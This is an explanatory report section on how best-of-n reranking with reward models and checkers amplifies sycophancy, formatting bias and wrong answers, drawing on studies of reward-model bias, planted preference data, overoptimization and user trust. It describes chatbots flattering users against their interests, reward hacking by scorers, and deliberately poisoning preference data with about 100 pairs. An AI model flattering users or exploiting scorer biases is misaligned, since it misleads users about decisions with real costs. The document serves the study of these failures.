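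Shapira and colleagues tested only three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They chose public models that had learned from human comparisons and could score 128 replies per prompt without too much compute. A positive tilt was about equally common in all three, which suggests that size makes little difference within this range. But companies often use much larger scorers trained on private data, and these could be better or worse.

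The tilt may also partly reflect style. For agreeing replies, the researchers told the model to justify the user's view and never acknowledge that it could be wrong. For correcting replies, they told it to check the facts carefully. The agreeing replies may therefore have sounded more encouraging and more certain, and reward models could favour that style whatever the content. The researchers also did not control for length or warmth of tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that sycophancy and length tend to go together, so length could matter.

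This affects the 30–40% figure more than the best-of-n result. A prompt might have a positive tilt only because the agreeing replies sounded more confident, so the figure may overstate how often scorers reward agreement itself. But in the best-of-n test, the researchers counted how many winning replies agreed with the user, so the increase on positive-tilt prompts is an increase in agreement, whether the scorer rewarded the agreement or something that came with it.

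The prompts also cover a narrow range. They were mostly trivia, exam-style questions and common misconceptions, in which the user either doubts the chatbot's first answer or tentatively suggests their own. One sample prompt asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no wrong answer for the chatbot to agree with. These prompts are not much like asking for an opinion on a business the user is about to put $20,000 into.

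### Planting a bias in the training data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately biased the scorer, whereas the experiments above all used scorers with the biases they already had. They studied formatting instead of flattery. Formatting is easier to measure because software can count bold type and lists without a judge's opinion.

They removed every example containing the format in question from a set of preference data. They then added a small number of pairs whose replies were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list. They trained a reward model on the mixture and measured how often it scored the formatted version of an otherwise identical reply higher. An unbiased scorer would do so 50% of the time.

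| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Favours bold type | Favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to turn an almost neutral scorer into one that favoured lists more than 70% of the time.

The researchers then used four of these scorers for best-of-n, with up to 256 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One scorer had no planted pairs, one had 1.4% with bold type, one had 1.4% with lists, and one had 0.7% with bold type and 1.4% with lists. With the last scorer, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of winners with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

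Both formats also became more common with the scorer that had no planted pairs, so planting did not cause the whole increase. Removing every example of a format from the training data evidently doesn't make a scorer neutral toward it. That scorer still scored bold type slightly higher, and well-organized replies may score higher for other reasons and happen to contain more lists. But the increase was typically larger with the scorers trained on planted pairs, which is good evidence that a bias in the training data can pass through the scorer into the replies users receive.

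The increase is modest given how strong the planted preference was. The scorer with both biases favoured bold type in 83% of otherwise identical pairs, yet choosing from 256 drafts made bold type only 9 percentage points more common. The most likely reason is that real drafts differ in much more than formatting, and the other differences usually determine which draft scores highest. For some prompts, all or none of the drafts may also have bold type, so selection can't make it more common. Similarly, a scorer's preference for flattery in carefully matched pairs can greatly exaggerate its effect on selection from a batch of ordinary replies.

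If flattery works like formatting, a few raters who consistently reward it could bias a scorer even when it also learns from millions of other people's ratings. But planted pairs give an unusually clean signal, because the two replies differ in nothing else. In ordinary ratings, flattery is mixed with accuracy, length and other qualities, so the same number of biased ratings would probably have a weaker effect.

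Zhang and colleagues also tested existing scorers on 200 matched pairs for each of several features, including an eager opening such as "Sure, I can help with that!" GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favoured the eager version 88.75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The figure for six other scorers ranged from 21% to 85%. Whether a larger n makes a chatbot sound more eager probably depends on which scorer the company uses.

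### Instructions to judges and profiles of users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta studied whether a chatbot's agreement with its user comes from human ratings, judges' instructions or the personal information it has about the user. Their main experiments do not vary n, but they help explain why results differ among experiments that do.

Their analysis of human ratings gives little reason to expect agreement to rise on every prompt. In all three datasets, the preferred and rejected replies most often agreed with the user to the same degree. This happened in 39.6% of comparisons in hh-rlhf, 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 69.8% in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement also varied with the kind of claim, so a scorer trained on such data could easily favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, which is the pattern Shapira and colleagues found.

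A judge's instructions can favour agreement more uniformly. In this study, Claude Opus wrote the scoring instructions from requests that did not mention sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The effect of these instructions on the model trained with them grew steadily during training. The gap in inappropriate agreement between emphasizing a value and suppressing it was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended. More training steps strengthen selection much as more candidates do, although the two are not interchangeable.

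With a neutral judge, the model agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time at the end of training. The average was 39.9% when the judge emphasized one of the values. The largest gap between opposite instructions was 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

Personal information had a larger effect. Many chatbots now place a summary of what they know about the user before each question. When the researchers added a one-paragraph profile that matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement, so prompt length alone does not explain the increase.

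A profile changes the drafts that a reranker chooses from. If it raised the share of agreeing drafts for a prompt from 15% to 22%, a scorer choosing among four candidates could pick an agreeing draft at most 63% of the time, up from 48%. The actual effect would depend on the scorer. A reranker could therefore seem harmless in a test without profiles but pick flattering replies once the company added a memory feature. The researchers tested profiles on single replies, so they did not measure how profiles and reranking combine.

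These figures depend on an automated grader, which judged both whether the user's claim was valid and whether the reply challenged it. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 replies. But the users and their profiles were synthetic, and the messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the rates don't show how often real chatbots agree inappropriately.

### Confident tone

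No published experiment appears to vary n and measure how confident the winning replies sound. The nearest evidence is about scorers' preferences. For example, Leng and colleagues found that replies with a high confidence rating attached received higher scores. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n in 540 configurations to study confidence that a model reports as a number. But their score rewarded accurate confidence and permission to act without human approval, so it didn't predict what users would like.

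Since most scorers penalize hedging, a larger n should make hedged replies rarer. Suppose 40% of drafts are hedged and have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the rest have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2. Hedged replies would make up 24% of winners at n = 4 and 5% at n = 16. As in the soup example, these figures depend on an artificial cutoff at the top of the score range, so the real decline could be much slower.

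A test would also need to separate justified doubt from unjustified doubt. If a scorer can recognize correct answers to some degree, the selected replies become more accurate as n rises and need fewer hedges, so a fall in hedging would be partly an improvement. Researchers could draw a large batch of replies to questions with known answers and track how often the selected replies that are wrong express doubt. If that rate fell as n rose, a smaller share of wrong answers would come with a warning.

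## Is a flattering winner a scoring error or a correct prediction?

If a reranker picks candidate D for the soup plan, the reason may be mispredicted approval, where the user finds D's gushing embarrassing and would have preferred the plain correction in A. It may instead be misplaced approval, where the user loves D, as the scorer predicted, and goes on to lose $2 a bowl. The user sees the same reply either way, but with a more accurate scorer, the reranker would stop picking D in the first case and pick it more reliably in the second.

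A flattering winner can be either. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured agreeable replies much more often than people did, so they mispredicted approval. But a perfectly trained scorer reproduces whatever taste for agreement its raters have.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

The highest of several uncertain scores is probably an overestimate, even if the scorer is right on average. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the winner has usually paid too much. In best-of-n, most winning drafts come top partly because users would like them and partly because the scorer happened to overrate them.

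Suppose that each score is the approval a reply would receive plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves and vary equally from draft to draft. On average, half of a draft's lead in score then reflects higher approval. Let one point be one standard deviation of approval. The highest-scoring of four drafts scores an average of 1.46 points above the average draft, but users like it only 0.73 points more. With 64 drafts, the lead in score is 3.3 points and the lead in approval is 1.7.

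The overestimate grows with n, but so does the real advantage. The winner's curse makes scores a poor guide to how much selection has helped, but it doesn't make selection harmful. It favours flattery only if the scorer overrates flattering replies more than others.

### The over-optimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how quality can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, and other reward models learned from those labels. The experiment then selected replies with one of these learned scorers and checked them with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over the base model followed the curve

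gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out.

Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaked at 25 candidates, then 4 candidates would give 78% of the peak gain, 100 would give 93%, and 1,000 would give 62%. Winners would not become as bad as a random draft until about 23,000 candidates. With a worse scorer, whose gain peaked at 4 candidates, the gain would disappear by about 34.

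Larger scorers did better in this experiment, and α and β changed smoothly with the scorer's size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the effect of more training data was harder to summarize. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open models and up to 12,500 candidates. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Larger scorers and more data again improved the replies that best-of-n selected.

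These experiments cannot detect misplaced approval, because they define quality as the gold model's score. If the gold model had scored flattery higher, more flattering winners would have looked like an improvement. The curve measures only how far a scorer departs from the source of its labels.

### Enormous errors

Whether adding candidates eventually lowers the winner's quality depends partly on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that are the sum of a reply's true quality and an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, more candidates never hurt. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, quality levels off. If the tails are heavier still, the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of an ordinary reply.

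For example, suppose that 20% of drafts are good, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are ordinary, with a true quality of 0. A draft that scores 10 is either good with an error of 9 or ordinary with an error of 10. The table gives the probability that it is good.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (standard deviation 1) | 53% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
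| Laplace (scale 1) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 43% | 39% | 27% | 21% |

If scoring errors follow a bell curve, an error of 10 is more than 10,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is almost proof that the draft is good. If they follow a heavy-tailed t distribution, an error of 10 is two-thirds as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is weak evidence about the draft, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence at all.

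The decline can begin at a number of candidates far larger than a company tests. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found a decline for t distributions with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. They found no decline with 30 degrees of freedom, although their theory implies that quality must fall in that case too at some larger number of candidates.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result and then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used Starling-RM to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but it doesn't settle whether flattery is a problem. The theory that makes light tails reassuring assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice.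 A scorer that consistently overrates flattering replies can do harm without making any very large errors.

Best-of-n is also slow to reach extreme scores as n increases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of distributions, including some with heavy tails.

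### Average quality or win rate

Whether best-of-n is optimal also depends on how researchers measure success. Huang and colleagues, in an earlier analysis, measured average quality and concluded that best-of-n is not optimal, except when replies are simply right or wrong and n is chosen well. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, or how often the selected reply is truly better than an ordinary draft. By that measure, best-of-n is optimal when n is chosen well. Too large an n can still make results worse by either measure.

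Win rate and the average effect on users can differ sharply when a few replies are much worse than the rest. Suppose selection gives 99 users in 100 a slightly more pleasant reply, worth one point each, and persuades the last to mortgage a house to fund a soup company, leaving that user 200 points worse off. The win rate is 99%, but users are on average about one point worse off.

Sriraman and Block argue for the win rate because reward models learn from comparisons, which show the order of replies but not the size of the gaps between them. That is a good reason to use the win rate for studying predictions of approval. But when people ask about their savings or health, the size of the worst losses matters a great deal.

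### When people approve of replies that serve them badly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 2,405 people in three experiments on personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply to it. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The replies either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it.

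Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the endorsing chatbot. But they came away 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

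A scorer trained on these quality ratings would learn, correctly, that people prefer endorsement. Endorsement was most clearly bad advice in the imagined conflicts, which came from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so they don't show whether people were rewarding endorsement or punishing disapproval.

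In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then choose which to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

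In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those assigned to the neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers registered this measure as exploratory. A company that looked only at ratings of the conversations would have seen an improvement.

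The choice experiment also shows that a flattering winner can be a correct prediction for the majority and an error for many other users. A scorer that predicted everyone would prefer the sycophantic chatbot would be wrong about 45.4% of these users.

### When more flattery stops winning approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss public policy with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one on satisfaction, trust or respect.

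The researchers also tested the four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. Final accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. User ratings barely reflected the difference between the last two. But the ratings came from a different task, so the study doesn't show that people would like the strongly sycophantic version while it was misleading them about facts. The accuracy-first version may also have lost approval because of its tone.

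In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), extra sycophancy slightly reduced approval. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised, and the more sycophantic one did so in 77%. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was only marginally significant.

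Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that choices converged because people expect some slant and allow for it. In support of this, the chatbot moderated choices more among people who used AI at least weekly.

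Somewhat sycophantic advice can therefore be better than no advice. But a reranker chooses between replies, so the comparison between the two chatbots is more relevant. The moderating effect was 0.22 standard deviations with the less sycophantic chatbot and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, with the more sycophantic one, which also gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. Ratings of usefulness fell too, as they should have, but only by about 2%, which a company could easily have missed.

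The kind of flattery matters as well as the amount. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), people read other users' conversations and rated the chatbot. They trusted chatbots less when they seemed to grovel (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples) and more when they seemed enthusiastic (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreeing with users lowered their trust in a chatbot that also complimented them, but raised their trust in one with a neutral tone.

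An accurate approval scorer might therefore reject D for gushing and choose a more restrained reply that still says volume will fix the margin. The user would lose just as much money, and the reply would be harder to recognize as sycophantic.

People may tolerate sycophancy less when they can check the answer. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), participants answered factual questions with either a deliberately sycophantic chatbot or standard ChatGPT, and could verify the answers. Those with the sycophantic chatbot trusted it less, both in what they reported and in how they used it. Some users also complain about sycophancy unprompted. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in about 9.5% of the online discussions it analysed, although other users valued the support.

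Most of these results fit a pattern in which approval rises as a chatbot goes from disapproving to agreeable, then levels off and eventually falls. Cheng and colleagues compared disapproval with endorsement, the range where approval rises steeply. The ordinary chatbots in the other two studies were already agreeable, so making them more sycophantic didn't raise approval. If this is right, an accurate scorer would make a blunt base model's replies more flattering, but only up to the level that users like. A reranker that went past that level would be mispredicting approval.

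### Is approval a fair measure of what users want?

There is a good case that a flattering winner is a correct prediction. Users know what they came for, often when the company doesn't. Somebody who wants comfort after an argument benefits from feeling understood, and many of the people who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot said they chose it because it made them feel understood. They don't seem to have mistaken it for the best adviser. A company that overrides such choices has to decide for itself what is good for its users, and it may decide badly or in its own interest.

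The case is weaker when people misunderstand what they are approving of. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who likes D because it seems honest has not chosen flattery over honesty. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey on what people expect from AI, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

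Users also usually approve of a reply before they see its consequences. They can tell at once whether it is clear, kind and on topic, so approval is a reasonable measure of those qualities, but it is a poor measure of whether the soup company will make money, which is what the user asked about.

### What a more accurate scorer changes

The bell-curve example can separate the two failures. If a score is the sum of actual approval A and an error e, its covariance with flattery g has two parts:

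Cov(g, score) = Cov(g, A) + Cov(g, e).

Cov(g, A) is positive if users actually like the more flattering drafts, and Cov(g, e) is positive if the scorer overrates them. Selection depends only on the sum of the two covariances.

Suppose that approval, error and flattery are each measured in standard deviations, and that flattery's covariances with approval and error add up to 0.3. The winner of 16 drafts is then 0.37 standard deviations more flattering than an ordinary draft. If a larger scorer and more data remove the error completely, the effect on this shift depends on where the 0.3 came from. If it all came from the scorer's error, the shift falls to zero. If it all came from users' taste, the shift rises to 0.53, because error no longer affects which draft wins. Two companies with equally flattering chatbots could therefore make the same improvement to their scorers, and one chatbot would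 become less flattering while the other became more so.

Real improvements to a scorer would be only partial, and more data helps only if it comes from the people whose approval the scorer is meant to predict. A scorer trained on strangers' ratings could keep mispredicting users' approval no matter how many strangers the company paid.

### How to tell which failure a product has

A company could randomly assign users to different values of n, including 1. Besides the score, it could measure actual approval, using fresh reactions of the kind the scorer predicts, and benefit to the user, using a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user liked the reply.

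| Actual approval as n rises | Benefit as n rises | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Selection is helping |
| Falls | Falls | Mispredicted approval |
| Rises | Falls | Misplaced approval |
| Falls | Rises | Mispredicted approval, but users gain from replies they like less |

The score can't be used to detect a scoring error, because the winner's average score rises with n whether or not users' actual approval does. Actual approval will also lag behind the score because of the winner's curse, so a gap between them alone doesn't indicate failure. The warning sign is actual approval levelling off or falling as n increases.

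Benefit is harder to measure. For questions with known answers, the company can count correct replies. For advice, it can ask experts to compare replies without telling them which scored higher, or ask users weeks later how the advice turned out, though those who followed bad advice may be harder to reach. It can also give users the missing facts and ask them to rate the reply again. If the soup entrepreneur stops liking D after learning that each bowl sells at a loss, the original approval was misplaced.

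The company should separate the results by type of request, since the model could be mispredicting approval on factual questions but correctly predicting, on personal ones, that users will approve of a reply that doesn't deserve it. Relying on rare reactions also takes a lot of data. If one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, reliably detecting a 10% change in that rate takes about 1.6 million replies in each group. Asking a random sample of users directly takes far fewer replies, but being asked may make people more critical.

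Chai measured only conversation length as it raised n, so its test cannot distinguish a scoring error from a correct prediction of misplaced approval. In Meta's results, hearts rose while helpfulness scores fell, which fits misplaced approval. But these results came from training, so they only suggest what a reranker would do.

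## How does this differ from selecting the correct answer?

Best-of-n can use a checker in place of an approval scorer. The system still draws n candidates, but the checker gives each one a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. If several pass, the system picks one at random. If none pass, it can tell the user that it has no answer, whereas an approval scorer always ranks some reply first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses "verification" for accepting or rejecting each reply on its own and "ranking" for choosing the best of several.

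### What a checker ignores

Suppose the soup entrepreneur asks how much the business would lose by selling a thousand bowls, and the figure in the answer key is $2,000. A correctness check passes a reply that gives this figure and fails one that predicts a profit, whatever the user hopes to hear. An approval scorer can score the same reply differently depending on what the user believes, as the reward models in *One Bias After Another* did.

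A checker also gives every passing reply the same score. A blunt "$2,000" scores 1, and so does "$2,000" with a compliment attached, so compliments are as common among winners as among the drafts that pass. Any tie for the top score limits selection strength. If 28% of drafts pass, selection can make a passing draft at most 1/0.28, or about 3.6, times as common among winners as among all drafts. An approval scorer can still rank the correct replies by warmth or confidence.

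Engineers can check a checker's verdicts against facts that don't depend on the user. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to copy one list of numbers into another. Instead, it made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. The program passed all 16 tests used to judge it but failed four of eight more thorough tests, and anyone who runs those eight tests will get the same result.

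Audits also find checkers that reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers of a software benchmark, of which 24 denied credit for correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. Engineers auditing an approval scorer in the same way would have to ask users whether they liked the reply, and even perfect agreement between the scorer and the users would not show that the reply was right.

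A checker, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker, is meant to score replies without regard to the user's reaction. Shapira and colleagues point out that if its score favours bad replies, somebody has specified it wrongly. Engineers can fix the tests, whereas more data from raters who like agreement would only reproduce their bias. A checker therefore keeps misplaced approval from influencing the selection, but a correct reply can still serve the user badly, for example by giving the right figure without explaining where it comes from.

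### Accuracy with a perfect checker and a leaky one

Suppose 20% of the drafts for a question are correct. A perfect checker finds a correct answer whenever a batch of n drafts contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^n.

Now suppose that the checker also passes 10% of wrong drafts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. If a is the share of drafts that are both correct and accepted, and s is the share accepted in total, then

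probability of showing a correct answer = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor is the chance that at least one draft passes, and a/s is the chance that a randomly chosen passing draft is correct. Here a = 0.2 and s = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28.

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker, correct answer | 20% | 59% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Leaky checker, correct answer | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% |
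| Leaky checker, wrong answer | 8% | 21% | 28% | 29% |

In the remaining cases, no draft passes. With the leaky checker, accuracy levels off at 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. Generating more drafts raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing draft is correct.

Questions vary in difficulty, which makes extra drafts less useful. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten drafts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

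If a checker accepts some wrong answers, drawing more drafts can lead to many more errors on hard questions. Suppose that 40% of drafts are correct on half of the questions, and none are correct on the other half. The checker accepts every correct draft and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted draft. Going from 4 drafts to 16 raises the share of questions answered correctly from 40% to 43%, but it raises the share answered wrongly from 23% to 47%. Almost all of the added errors are on the questions with no correct drafts, where each extra draft is only another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

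Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in code. They drew up to 200 programs per task, kept the first one to pass HumanEval's ordinary unit tests, and then checked it with a much larger set of tests. One program that passed the ordinary tests was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they analyzed, even if attempts cost nothing.

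They also found that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar measured the share of a model's wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These results are compatible because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that the small fraction that pass can outnumber its correct ones, while a strong model makes fewer but subtler mistakes. A company that upgrades its base model should therefore measure its checker's error rate again.

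A checker that rejects correct work does the most harm when there are few other drafts to choose from. Iyengar reports that filtering a coding agent's single attempt through a language-model verifier cut the share of software issues the agent resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### When a learned scorer picks the answer

Even when a question has a right answer, engineers often have no way to check for it automatically, because the system has to respond before anyone has written an answer key. They may then use a learned scorer and hope that correct answers score highest.

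Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with up to 512 drafts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500 problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on the difficult reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard. With two other reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

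For one problem, the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies was long and orderly but wrong. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The reply correctly gave David 100 pounds, but then gave Raymond half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's. It reported a difference of 50 pounds between Raymond and David, when the correct answer is 100.

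These curves are strong evidence that a learned scorer can become less accurate at selecting correct answers when n is large, but the OpenAssistant scorer was trained on people's preferences, not on answers labelled right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a scorer trained to predict approval is used to pick correct answers. The long reply also ignored the required answer format, so part of the decline may come from worse formatting rather than worse reasoning. Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by penalizing replies unlike those the base model usually writes.

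Asking a judge directly whether an answer is correct is closer to what a checker does, but judges make similar mistakes to one another. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points at n = 64.

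Ranking drafts by a finer score than pass/fail doesn't reliably select correct answers. Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, selected correct answers on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on n, compared with about 81% for the judges' pass/fail verdicts. On GPQA, its accuracy was only about 43%, lower than that of a single judge's verdict. Iyengar's explanation is that picking the top draft depends on the scorer's accuracy at the very top of its range, not across all the drafts it accepts.

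### Tests that inherit the user's mistake

A checker is independent of the user's opinion only if that opinion didn't influence whoever wrote the checker. Chatbots increasingly have to write their own tests, and the model that writes the tests usually gets the same prompt as the model that writes the drafts, including any opinion the user states there.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one false statement to programming tasks, such as that a list was already sorted, without changing what a correct program had to do. A model drafted 64 programs per task, and a verifier given the same false statement wrote tests to choose among them. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of HumanEval+ tasks with a correct final program fell from 85.8% to 72.0%.

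Part of this fall came from worse drafts, but selection also got worse. The system picked a wrong program when a correct one was in the batch on 12.0% of tasks, up from 4.7%. The tests had changed predictably, since a verifier that wrongly treats the list as sorted writes fewer tests with unsorted lists, which would expose the mistake.

When He and colleagues kept the same programs but removed the false statement from the verifier's prompt, the system missed fewer correct programs. In a separate comparison with a smaller Qwen model, adding more tests from a verifier given the false statement raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, while a separate check for programs that relied on the statement raised it by 4.7 points. Hiding the user's opinion from the verifier therefore seems more useful than writing more tests. The experiment is harsher than most conversations, though, because the prompt presented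 the false statement as part of the task. A programmer would be right to rely on a real guarantee, such as that a list is sorted.

Tests can also fail without any false premise, because correct and incorrect programs can behave the same way on them. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) used model-written tests to choose among 500 programs per task. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, about 80% of tasks had at least one correct program in the batch, but the system selected a correct one for only 54.7%. The best possible use of the same test results would have reached only 61.7%.

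### Requests that have no checker

Approval tracks correctness to some extent when users can check the answer. A user who runs the chatbot's code and sees it crash is unlikely to send a heart. But a user who can't check a claim can only react to how plausible it sounds, so approval is likely to be least informative about correctness where the user most needs the chatbot to be right.

Requests for advice, feedback on creative work or comfort after an argument often have no reference answer to check a response against. *ELEPHANT* (2025) studied such requests and found that chatbots protected the user's self-image far more often than people did. The preference datasets it examined rewarded this behaviour, so a reward model trained on them would probably favour it too.

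A judge with written principles may not be a good substitute for a checker, because even a clear principle can have little influence on which reply the judge prefers. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared replies according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

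### Approval as a tie-breaker

When a checker covers at least part of a request, a company could combine it with an approval scorer by discarding every draft that fails the checker and showing the remaining draft with the highest approval score. This seems to offer both accuracy and a pleasant tone, and a perfect checker would prevent the system from endorsing any mistake it covers. However, the system would still rank correct replies by approval, which a checker alone would not do.

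Suppose that 20% of drafts are correct, and that 10% of both correct and incorrect drafts gush over the user. The approval scorer ranks every gushing draft above every draft that doesn't gush. The figures below give the share of users who receive a gushing reply when their batch contains at least one correct draft.

| How the system chooses | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest approval score | 34% | 81% | Over 99% |
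| Random correct draft | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct draft with the highest approval score | 13% | 28% | 73% |

With 16 drafts, only about three are correct, so the approval model has few replies to rank. With 64 drafts, about 13 are correct, and most users get a gushing reply. The checker slows the growth of flattery as the number of drafts rises, but doesn't stop it.

Other biases remain in the same way if the checker tests only the final answer. Among correct replies, an approval scorer can still give a higher score to one that is longer, leaves out a justified caveat, or presents the facts in the most flattering order. For example, a reply could correctly report that the soup business would lose $2,000, then add that many great companies lost money at first.

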